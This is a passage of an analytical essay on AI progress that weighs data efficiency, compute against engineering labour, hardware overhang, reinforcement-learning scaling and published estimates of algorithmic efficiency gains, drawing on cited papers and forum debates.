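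Extrapolated to unlimited model size and number of models, the combination matched the baseline with 5.17 times less data. A single model, eight times smaller than the group and trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. So the extra compute is needed mostly during training, not at every query.

A 30-fold error in weight decay is large enough to cast doubt on any comparison that used an ordinary value for the next-word model. Diffusion might still keep its advantage, since retuning could improve it as well. The established method could have been made several times more sample-efficient, but hardly anyone had looked for those gains while fresh text was plentiful. A new method promoted as needing less data will therefore be compared with a baseline whose own data efficiency has only begun to improve. However, these experiments used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth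 of the estimated stock of text, and the forecast that the gains persist at larger sizes rests on fitted curves.

### Would a better learner need more compute per example?

People learn from far less data than any of these models. Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens before adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as many, and one trained on 200 trillion uses a million times as many.

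Patel answers the main objections to this comparison. One is that evolution may have done the equivalent of pre-training, but the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Another is that counting sight and other senses raises the data in a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data and are no less intelligent.

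Larger models learn more per token, but the scaling law suggests that size alone would not close the gap in data efficiency between models and people. In L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, making the model infinitely large removes only the term with N. With the Chinchilla exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the model term is 0.82 times as large as the data term when model size and data are optimally balanced. Without the model term, the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returns to its earlier value, so the data can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. Kim and colleagues found a similar figure by a different method, but the gap between models and people is a factor of thousands or more. The calculation applies to the present recipe, and another recipe could have other exponents.

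Some doubt that the gap is real. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people's thirty hours of learning to drive are fine-tuning after about two decades of pre-training. In a reply below the post, its author puts the probability at about 60% that a much larger version of an existing reinforcement-learning system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computers now in Tesla's cars. Patel also counts a teenager's first 16 years as training data, but still finds that Waymo and Tesla use at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more. The disagreement is partly about whether a bigger model counts as the same method.

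If a future paradigm does learn as efficiently as people, it may pay for this in compute. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unfinished essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020, arranges learning methods by how well they generalise and gives each a very rough training cost:

| Level | Examples | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Tables of word sequences | about 1 |
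| Shallow learning | Word vectors, simple classifiers | about 10^4 |
| Deep learning | Language models, image networks | about 10^11 |
| Unknown | The human brain | about 10^15 |

The essay infers that the next level will use much more computation on each piece of data than deep learning does and will be more unwieldy, just as deep learning was a step up from earlier methods in both respects. It argues that changing the architecture won't be enough to reach that level, because architecture gives a constant multiplier, while the slope depends on the learning rule, which has stayed basically the same since 1986. Merrill and colleagues measured data constants for their hybrid that fit this view. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper slope for transformers, which doesn't fit it, although they measured compute rather than data.

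Three known levels are weak evidence for a prediction about a fourth. Among these three, methods that use more compute per example have generalised better, but the three weren't chosen at random, and many other compute-heavy methods learned nothing useful. *Thoughts on AGI Essays* expects the next level to need less compute, as Byrnes does, but acknowledges having no evidence for that.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because compute per example and total compute are different quantities. At the essay's figure of 10^15 FLOP per token, training on the 200 million tokens of a childhood would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 500 times less than a 10^26 FLOP run. Including 100 billion tokens of sensory experience would bring the total to 10^26 FLOP, roughly what the largest developers already use. So even at that figure, a brain-like learner might fit comfortably within existing computing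 capacity. If the true figure were 10^18 FLOP per token, it would not fit, and a developer with that much compute might do just as well by training an ordinary language model.

Some researchers are already trying to get more out of each example. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a forum post from July 2025, collects methods that update the network several times on one input or let it revise its internal state before answering. Its main example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million weights and did well on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples and no general text. The post estimated a roughly 75% chance that a small language model of this type would match GPT-4 by February 2026.

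Commenters were doubtful. One compared the system to AlphaZero, which also had few weights and did only one thing. Another had read the code and thought the developers had trained on the evaluation tasks as well as the training tasks, which would make the 1,000-example figure misleading. A betting market on a similar claim stood at 9–12%. February 2026 has passed, and the leading language models are still large and pre-trained on enormous amounts of text. Good results on one kind of puzzle were weak evidence about sample efficiency in general, because a narrow task needs much less knowledge of the world.

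### When experience is the data

A method that learns by acting needs no archive, but it has to wait for the world to respond. If it needs a certain number of attempts at a task, then

time = attempts × duration of one attempt / number of attempts run at once

A million attempts of 10 seconds each, run 1,000 at a time, take under three hours. If each attempt is a week-long laboratory experiment, a million take 19 years, still run 1,000 at a time, and faster chips don't shorten that. A method that needed only 1,000 attempts could run them all at once and finish in a week. Sample efficiency therefore matters most where attempts are slow, and a new method could look unimpressive on text while being far ahead in robotics or experimental science.

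Running more copies also has a limit, because reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds so that later attempts come from an improved model. If each attempt takes a month, a hundred successive rounds take more than eight years, however many attempts run in parallel. The relevant time is how long the model takes, not how long a person would. The model may finish a person's month of programming in hours, but it can't shorten an experiment that requires waiting a month for cells to grow.

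People disagree about how much a shortage of environments has held the field back. A commenter on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* argues that it mostly hasn't. The rules of Go are simple to program, so nobody failed at Go because they lacked a simulator. Research on Atari games did not stall because there were too few of them, and OpenAI's Universe, a large collection of environments, failed for reasons other than a lack of tasks. The commenter adds that compute and data are the same thing in a simulator, because more compute produces more experience.

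That argument is convincing for games but less so for office work or research, where somebody has to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. Patel describes RLVR as a way of producing training data that takes hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. Since it works only on tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds, developers also buy demonstrations from human experts. He reckons that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, in specialities as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, and that the companies supplying these experts earn billions of dollars a year.

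Patel thinks a method can be extremely inefficient with data and still make money on common tasks, because a developer trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of uses. A more sample-efficient rival therefore has no great advantage where the established method's developers have already paid for the data. Its best opportunities are rare tasks, recent events and anything specific to one workplace.

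Examples of long projects are the hardest data to supply. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that a system able to work reliably for months would need examples of months-long work, and that their scarcity could delay progress by years or even decades. People rarely record such projects from start to finish, and checking only whether a project succeeded at the end gives very little information per month of work. The estimate assumes that models need long examples to learn long tasks. If they can instead combine what they learn from many shorter examples, most of the delay disappears.

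Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* expects data shortages to slow AI systems that improve their successors, but not to stop them, because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data and a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer. Losing the supply of human examples might make every step take, say, 50% longer, but if each step was already shorter than the last, that would still be true. This assumes that the slowdown is the same at every step. The assumption would fail if the problems left for each generation were the slowest to check, which is plausible because developers train first on whatever they can check quickly.

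## Compute and engineering labour: which runs short first

A developer with suitable data still needs chips for experiments and engineers. Each can partly replace the other. A good engineer may get an answer from a smaller experiment, and a laboratory with spare chips can try twenty settings instead of working out in advance which is best. Most of the evidence on this trade-off concerns language models and changes to their optimizers, architectures and training signals. The only estimates for a new learning principle are rough ones based on the brain.

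### Experiments and the final run

The final run produces the model that a company releases. Before it, the company trains smaller models to compare ideas, generates synthetic data, and sometimes trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on each part:

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
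|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each dollar spent on final runs, these companies spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on the rest of their research and development.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from their stock market listing documents. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports of figures OpenAI had shown to investors. Those figures included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread its research costs. The final-run costs are estimates for all three companies. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

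The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and machines wait between runs. If final runs took a tenth of the spending and reached 40% utilization, while everything else reached 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP and experiments would still use most of the compute.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The first developer of a new paradigm would have nobody to copy, so experiments would probably take an even larger share of its compute.

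Laboratories also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which at most 27% went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's filing also states that customers wanted more compute than the company had. Research therefore competes with paying users for compute even at a laboratory with a very large research budget, and a new method would have to compete with both.

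### What past innovations took to develop

The compute behind an individual idea is often tiny by comparison. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The list covers architectures, data handling, faster software, and changes to training such as new optimizers and loss functions. It leaves out post-training methods such as RLVR and contains no new learning principle.

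The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A modern chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second could repeat them in about 28 hours. AdamW took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP and FlashAttention 6.2 × 10^20. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to show that it still works. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among many chips, used machines with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, because a method for large clusters is hard to test on a small one.

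Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have been possible with hardware capped at eight H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Compute requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that took a noticeable amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Researchers may need larger experiments because the easy ideas have already been found, or they may run larger experiments just because they have the chips. Barnett's data don't show which explanation is right, and he expects that researchers with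 less compute would use it more carefully.

His totals also leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that such work accounts for much of laboratories' spending. Testing four hundred failed ideas at 10^19 FLOP each would use a hundred times as much compute as the transformer paper's experiments, and those tests would not appear in the paper.

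*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, is more pessimistic about research with little compute. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted innovations by whether they help at any scale or only with a lot of compute, and tested several on a model of 165 million weights. Three that help at any scale were layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range), a newer way to encode positions, and FlashAttention. Together, they improved the model about as much as using 3.5 times the training compute would have. The team put the transformer in the group that needs a lot of compute, and cite equivalent gains of 10 to 50 times for it at large scale.

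Another example is multi-query attention, in which all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, which matters a great deal for large models but hardly mattered for the small ones of 2019. The Chicago team measured no gain from it in training.

The evidence for this division is thin. The team ran its tests at only one size, and classified innovations partly by whether developers used them in small models too. Nearly every innovation in the compute-dependent group was the transformer or derived from it. Still, the broad result agrees with the larger experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's gain grew with compute.

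Josephson expects restrictions on chips to slow the discovery of the most valuable methods, and Barnett expects little effect, but they measured different things. Eight old GPUs were enough to invent the transformer and show that it worked, but nobody could have used them to measure its advantage at 10^23 FLOP. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress did not slow as the number of truly large runs fell. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. On either account, a poorly funded laboratory can invent a new architecture but will have more trouble convincing anyone to scale it up.

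### Hardware overhang

Once somebody is convinced, the chips are already there. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading developers had the use of these amounts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
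| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI concluded in a May 2026 analysis that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users.

Suppose that a small team develops a new method on eight H100s, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. In a month it can do 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A large laboratory then adopts the method and trains it on 100,000 of these chips for three months, using 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 37,500 times as much. With the illustrative γ of 0.15, this removes 79% of the loss above the irreducible level. The new method therefore makes most of its progress in one step, which requires no new idea or new chip. The established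 method already trains on the large cluster, so a next run three times as big would remove only 15% of its own loss above the irreducible level.

The overhang grows the longer a method takes to arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 100. Growth may fall short of that, because annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars.

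Several things make the overhang smaller in practice. The installed chips aren't idle, so a laboratory has to take them from other work. 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a share that a promising method could plausibly get. The method also needs enough data for the larger run, and its scaling law has to hold over an untested range. Finally, code written for eight chips doesn't run on 100,000. The team has to write a distributed version first, so a shortage of labour can delay the use of the chips.

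### A lifetime of computation

A brain-like method might need about as much computation as a human lifetime involves, which a commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* puts at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The commenter estimates that this much compute costs about $200,000 and will cost about $30,000 in five years. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, the computation would take about 208,000 chip-hours, or 24 years on one chip. If the work could be divided perfectly, 100,000 chips would take about two hours. If only 1,000 chips could share it, they would take about nine days.

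The $200,000 figure looks somewhat low, since it implies a price of 96 cents per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00, which would bring the cost of the run to between $310,000 and $625,000. Thousands of companies and university departments could afford that too.

Byrnes's own guess is much lower. He thinks one gaming GPU would be enough to train a system with human-level abilities from scratch, using at least 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts his upper limit at 2 × 10^22. He accepts that one gaming GPU might take many months, and expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Two weeks on ten H100s is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 60 times less than the commenter's lifetime estimate.

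Both figures depend on assumptions about what the brain computes, and nobody knows enough about that to rule either out. But there are good reasons to expect the first working system to need far more compute.

Early versions of an algorithm are usually inefficient. The same commenter expects that AI systems will at some stage need about 1,000 times a human lifetime of compute to match top experts, and that reaching the brain's efficiency from there would take a while. A run of that size would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 87 days on 100,000 chips. Only large laboratories could do it at first, and the commenter expects them to do so more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming GPU. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until nearly all of its parts were in place.

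Memory may also be a problem. Another commenter points out that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The commenter admits that a synapse need not correspond to a weight, and an artificial system might need far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the gaming GPU has thousands of times too little memory, however few operations the method needs.

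The lifetime estimate also covers only one successful run. If developers needed 100 full-length attempts to find a good recipe, they would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Evolution did some of this searching for the human brain, over many more lifetimes. One reader of Byrnes's essay asked why the estimate should start from a single lifetime rather than evolution. The first commenter replied that evolution searches very inefficiently, but its compute deserves some weight.

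Going beyond human level takes still more compute. The commenter estimates from AlphaZero's training that getting from a skilled Go player's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much. From a starting point of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that means 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.6 to 26 days on 100,000 chips. The estimate of returns to compute matters more here than the estimate of the starting point, and Go may be an unusually easy case. AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill with each tenfold increase in compute, but the commenter expects about 1.2 for AI systems that match top humans. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much compute, or nine years on 100,000 chips.

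### Reinforcement learning's move to large runs

RLVR, a new training signal for an existing architecture, is the most recent change whose compute requirements we can follow. It began as a small addition to pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes that DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours of RLVR for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RLVR compute for o3 as for the earlier o1.

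The research itself soon needed large runs. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing recipes, and one of their runs took 100,000. They found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score before this training, A is the ceiling the recipe approaches, C is the compute used, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model scores 24% when C is a tenth of M, 40% when C equals M, and 56% when C is ten times M. Small experiments would show little benefit, and very large ones would show that more compute adds almost nothing.

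Most details of the training recipe, such as how it averages the loss, mainly affected how fast the model approached its performance ceiling. Some choices changed the ceiling, and a recipe that performed best with little compute could fall behind with more. Developers therefore couldn't choose the best recipe from short runs alone, although a stable recipe's performance curve was predictable enough to extrapolate.

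RLVR also used chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume considerably lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, since the model has to generate its own attempts. Better software can recover some of the lost utilization, so compute and engineering were in short supply at the same time.

RLVR is some evidence against the expectation that a new method will continue to need little compute once it works. When RLVR began to produce good results, developers gave it much more compute. But every attempt takes a lot of compute because RLVR runs on transformers with many billions of weights. A small brain-like network would not need as much.

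### Trading labour for compute

Economists describe how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A simple formula for research output with equal weights is

output = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour and K is compute, both measured relative to today's level, so output starts at 1. When σ is large, more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When it is close to zero, output follows whichever input is scarcer. The table shows what extra labour achieves if compute stays fixed:

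| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with ten times the labour is close to the most it can ever do with its chips. Elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give similar results for ten times the labour but very different ones when labour grows far beyond that, so we can infer little about a huge increase in research staff from the effect of a modest one.

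The results also depend on giving labour and compute equal weights. In the early years of a paradigm, when a few people test ideas on small models, labour's weight may be 0.9. Ten times the labour then gives 5.3 times the output, even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If labour's weight is only 0.1, because most of the remaining work consists of large runs, the same increase gives 1.1 times the output. Labour's weight could easily fall from the first value to the second as a method develops.

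Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on AI laboratories. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with an elasticity near zero.

The definition of an experiment differs between the two models. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many chips, but the largest AI models also come to need ten times as much compute to train. The laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more experiments at the size of the largest models. It therefore has plenty of compute if useful research happens at a fixed size, but effectively no more than before if that research happens at the frontier.

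Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials. For now, whether compute or engineering labour runs short first depends on which of the two models is used, and the data don't show which is correct. For a new paradigm, much depends on the scale at which it starts to outperform the established method. If it does so at small scale, engineers can learn from small experiments, which is closer to the baseline model. If it does so only near 10^25 FLOP, the situation is closer to the alternative model, and hiring more engineers would help little.

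Later models of AI research have not resolved whether compute or engineering labour runs short first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) asks when AI labour can replace human labour in research. It assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Better AI systems can do more work per unit of compute, or they can take over some of the tasks that still need people. Under this assumption, doing more work on tasks already automated brings diminishing returns, and taking over the remaining tasks becomes more important.

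The model also includes a parameter, λ, for duplicated effort. Doubling research output multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so when λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so its results cannot show whether compute would run short.

### How far AI agents shorten the engineering

AI agents are already increasing the supply of engineering labour, though most of the figures come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has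 recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

These self-reported figures measure activity, which makes it hard to tell how much research they represent. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing usable counts as a full day. If an agent-day were equal to a human day, OpenAI's labour would have risen 4.1-fold and output 1.6-fold, assuming equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. If it were equal to a quarter of a human day, output would have risen 1.3-fold.

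There is less independent evidence. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents could build and test a new method before they could be trusted to judge whether it was any good.

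AI agents are still useful for a new paradigm, because much of the engineering it needs is easy to check. A new kernel must give the same output as a slow reference version, and a timer shows whether it is faster. That may be why an early version of Kimi K3 could do so much of its own kernel work. Distributed software can be checked in a similar way, since it must reproduce what a single chip would calculate. An agent can learn from these tests even if it has never seen the new method, though it probably starts with less relevant experience than it has with transformers.

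Faster engineering helps less with finding good hyperparameters, because every trial has to run. An agent can choose trials better, but to learn how a large model behaves after a month of training, it has to train one for a month or rely on an extrapolation. Suppose a method needs twelve months of engineering and then six months of waiting for experiments. Agents that do the engineering ten times as fast reduce the total from 18 months to 7.2, six of which are waiting. Speeding up the engineering further can't bring the total below six months unless the agents also find a way to run fewer or smaller experiments.

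Agents would affect Byrnes's forecast less, since he expects at most 30 person-years of work once a brain-like method is clearly relevant. A large company could supply that much labour in months without AI. Agents would matter more in the earlier period, when the method's few supporters have to build everything themselves. Agents could let such a group write its own kernels and tune its own baselines, which used to require a large team.

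Agents also use chips. At $600 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. At $7,000 a day, the total would be $1.75 million. These figures use customer prices, which include a profit, so OpenAI's own cost is lower, but more agent labour still leaves less compute for experiments and other work.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this in a model with two feedback loops. In one, better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. The strength of each loop is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when algorithms improve by 1%. The total is

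ε = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on the rate of progress)

If the rate of progress is proportional to A^ε, where A is the level of the algorithms, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − ε) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster only if ε is above 1. With invented values of 0.3 for the direct effect and 0.9 for the loop through capable AI, which add up to an ε of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If a shortage halves the strength of that loop, ε falls to 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% more time than the last.

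Cunningham and colleagues list several shortages that could weaken the loop. People may still have to do part of the research, experiments may need more compute than the laboratory has, or there may be too little compute to run the agents. The loop can also weaken one step earlier, when better algorithms exist but the developer lacks the training compute or data to turn them into a more capable model. A new paradigm could relieve one of these shortages without relieving the others. For instance, a sample-efficient method would reduce the need for data, but its developers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

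## How much efficiency is found after a method arrives

Once a new method has good settings, fast software and enough data, and first beats the established one, researchers may soon bring it close to its best possible performance. Alternatively, they may keep finding improvements for years that together make it hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes describes these expectations as two schools of thought and favours the first, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the best machine learning results of the time within three years, or 60 person-years of work. The second school expects the improvements to take many thousands of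 person-years.

Byrnes limits the first school's claim to doing the same thing more efficiently, so the discovery of a new paradigm is not a counterexample. The evidence covers optimizers, architectures, data and training recipes for image recognition and language models, and no new learning principle has a comparable record.

### The first long-run measurements

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in deep learning. On ImageNet, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match that accuracy, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

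GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. The reduction reached 11 and then 21 times with two networks from 2017, 25 times with one from 2018, and 44 times with EfficientNet in 2019. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the improvement came after the first two years, which fits the second school better.

However, the total depends heavily on the target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that choosing an easy or a difficult target could change the measured pace by about a factor of ten. Easy targets make progress look slower because older networks can reach them with modest extra compute.

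For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 models instead of retraining old ones. They replaced the model size N and the amount of data D in the Chinchilla scaling law with effective quantities that grow over time:

effective N = N · e^(a(Y − Y0)), effective D = D · e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of release, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. The formula treats a newer model as a larger old model trained on more data. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The fit gave a doubling every 8.4 months, which is growth by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. Ten years at that rate give a gain of about 20,000 times, close to the estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

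This formula assumes steady improvement at the same rate at every scale. The researchers also tried versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time, and some fitted the data almost as well. The data therefore don't show whether the field improved steadily or made a few changes that became more valuable as compute grew. The formula also assumes that all developers are equally efficient in any given year. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's lead researcher, reports Parker Whitfill's objection that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

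### Recent estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They related this score to training compute F by

score = k · ln F + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. At a fixed score, a rise in b reduces the compute needed by a factor of e^(rise/k). With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed falls about 6 times a year.

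They estimated k from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. If k is low, extra compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to better algorithms and data. The Llama 2 models imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a factor of 20. Across the three generations, the 95% intervals run from 1 (no progress) to 50.

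The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It measures how much less training compute later developers need each year to match an existing model. For each of several scores on a composite benchmark, the analysis fits a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. A weighted average of these lines gives about a 60-fold reduction a year, and the median gives a 16-fold reduction. The author's own estimate for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

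One critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made it easy for later models to beat them. When the author removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong. But the rates for individual scores still ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, a range too wide to take seriously as a measurement. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned for popular benchmarks, and many use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

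A larger study helps explain why such estimates are so high. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It separated progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies and models. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 a year measured between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods. But the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a fixed, fairly low score used 50 times less compute by the end. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000 times.

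Searching for the model that used the least compute at each date also selects for companies and models that happened to be unusually efficient. Even within a company, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. MIRI's method therefore partly measures how quickly others can catch up, but it exaggerates the general improvement in methods.

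The slowest recent estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a March 2026 post by a member of the team that compared LSTMs with transformers, puts the efficiency gain at about 1.6 times a year since GPT-2, with data and model size held fixed. Including better use of data raises it to 2.2 times a year.

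| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly reduction in training compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 times | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Score on a knowledge and reasoning test | 3.5 times | none |
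| MIRI, cheapest models | Composite benchmark score | 16–60 times | 2–200 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Loss on text, data and model size | 1.6 times | none |

The lowest estimates are those that hold the most factors fixed. A measure based on text loss mostly misses improvements from RLVR, while benchmark scores also reflect better data and training aimed at the tested skills. In his newsletter, Ho put total progress, including post-training, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He found this figure hard to explain because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and their designs aren't different enough to account for that. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements make up most of the difference, but isn't convinced that their combined effect is large enough.

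### Byrnes's accounting

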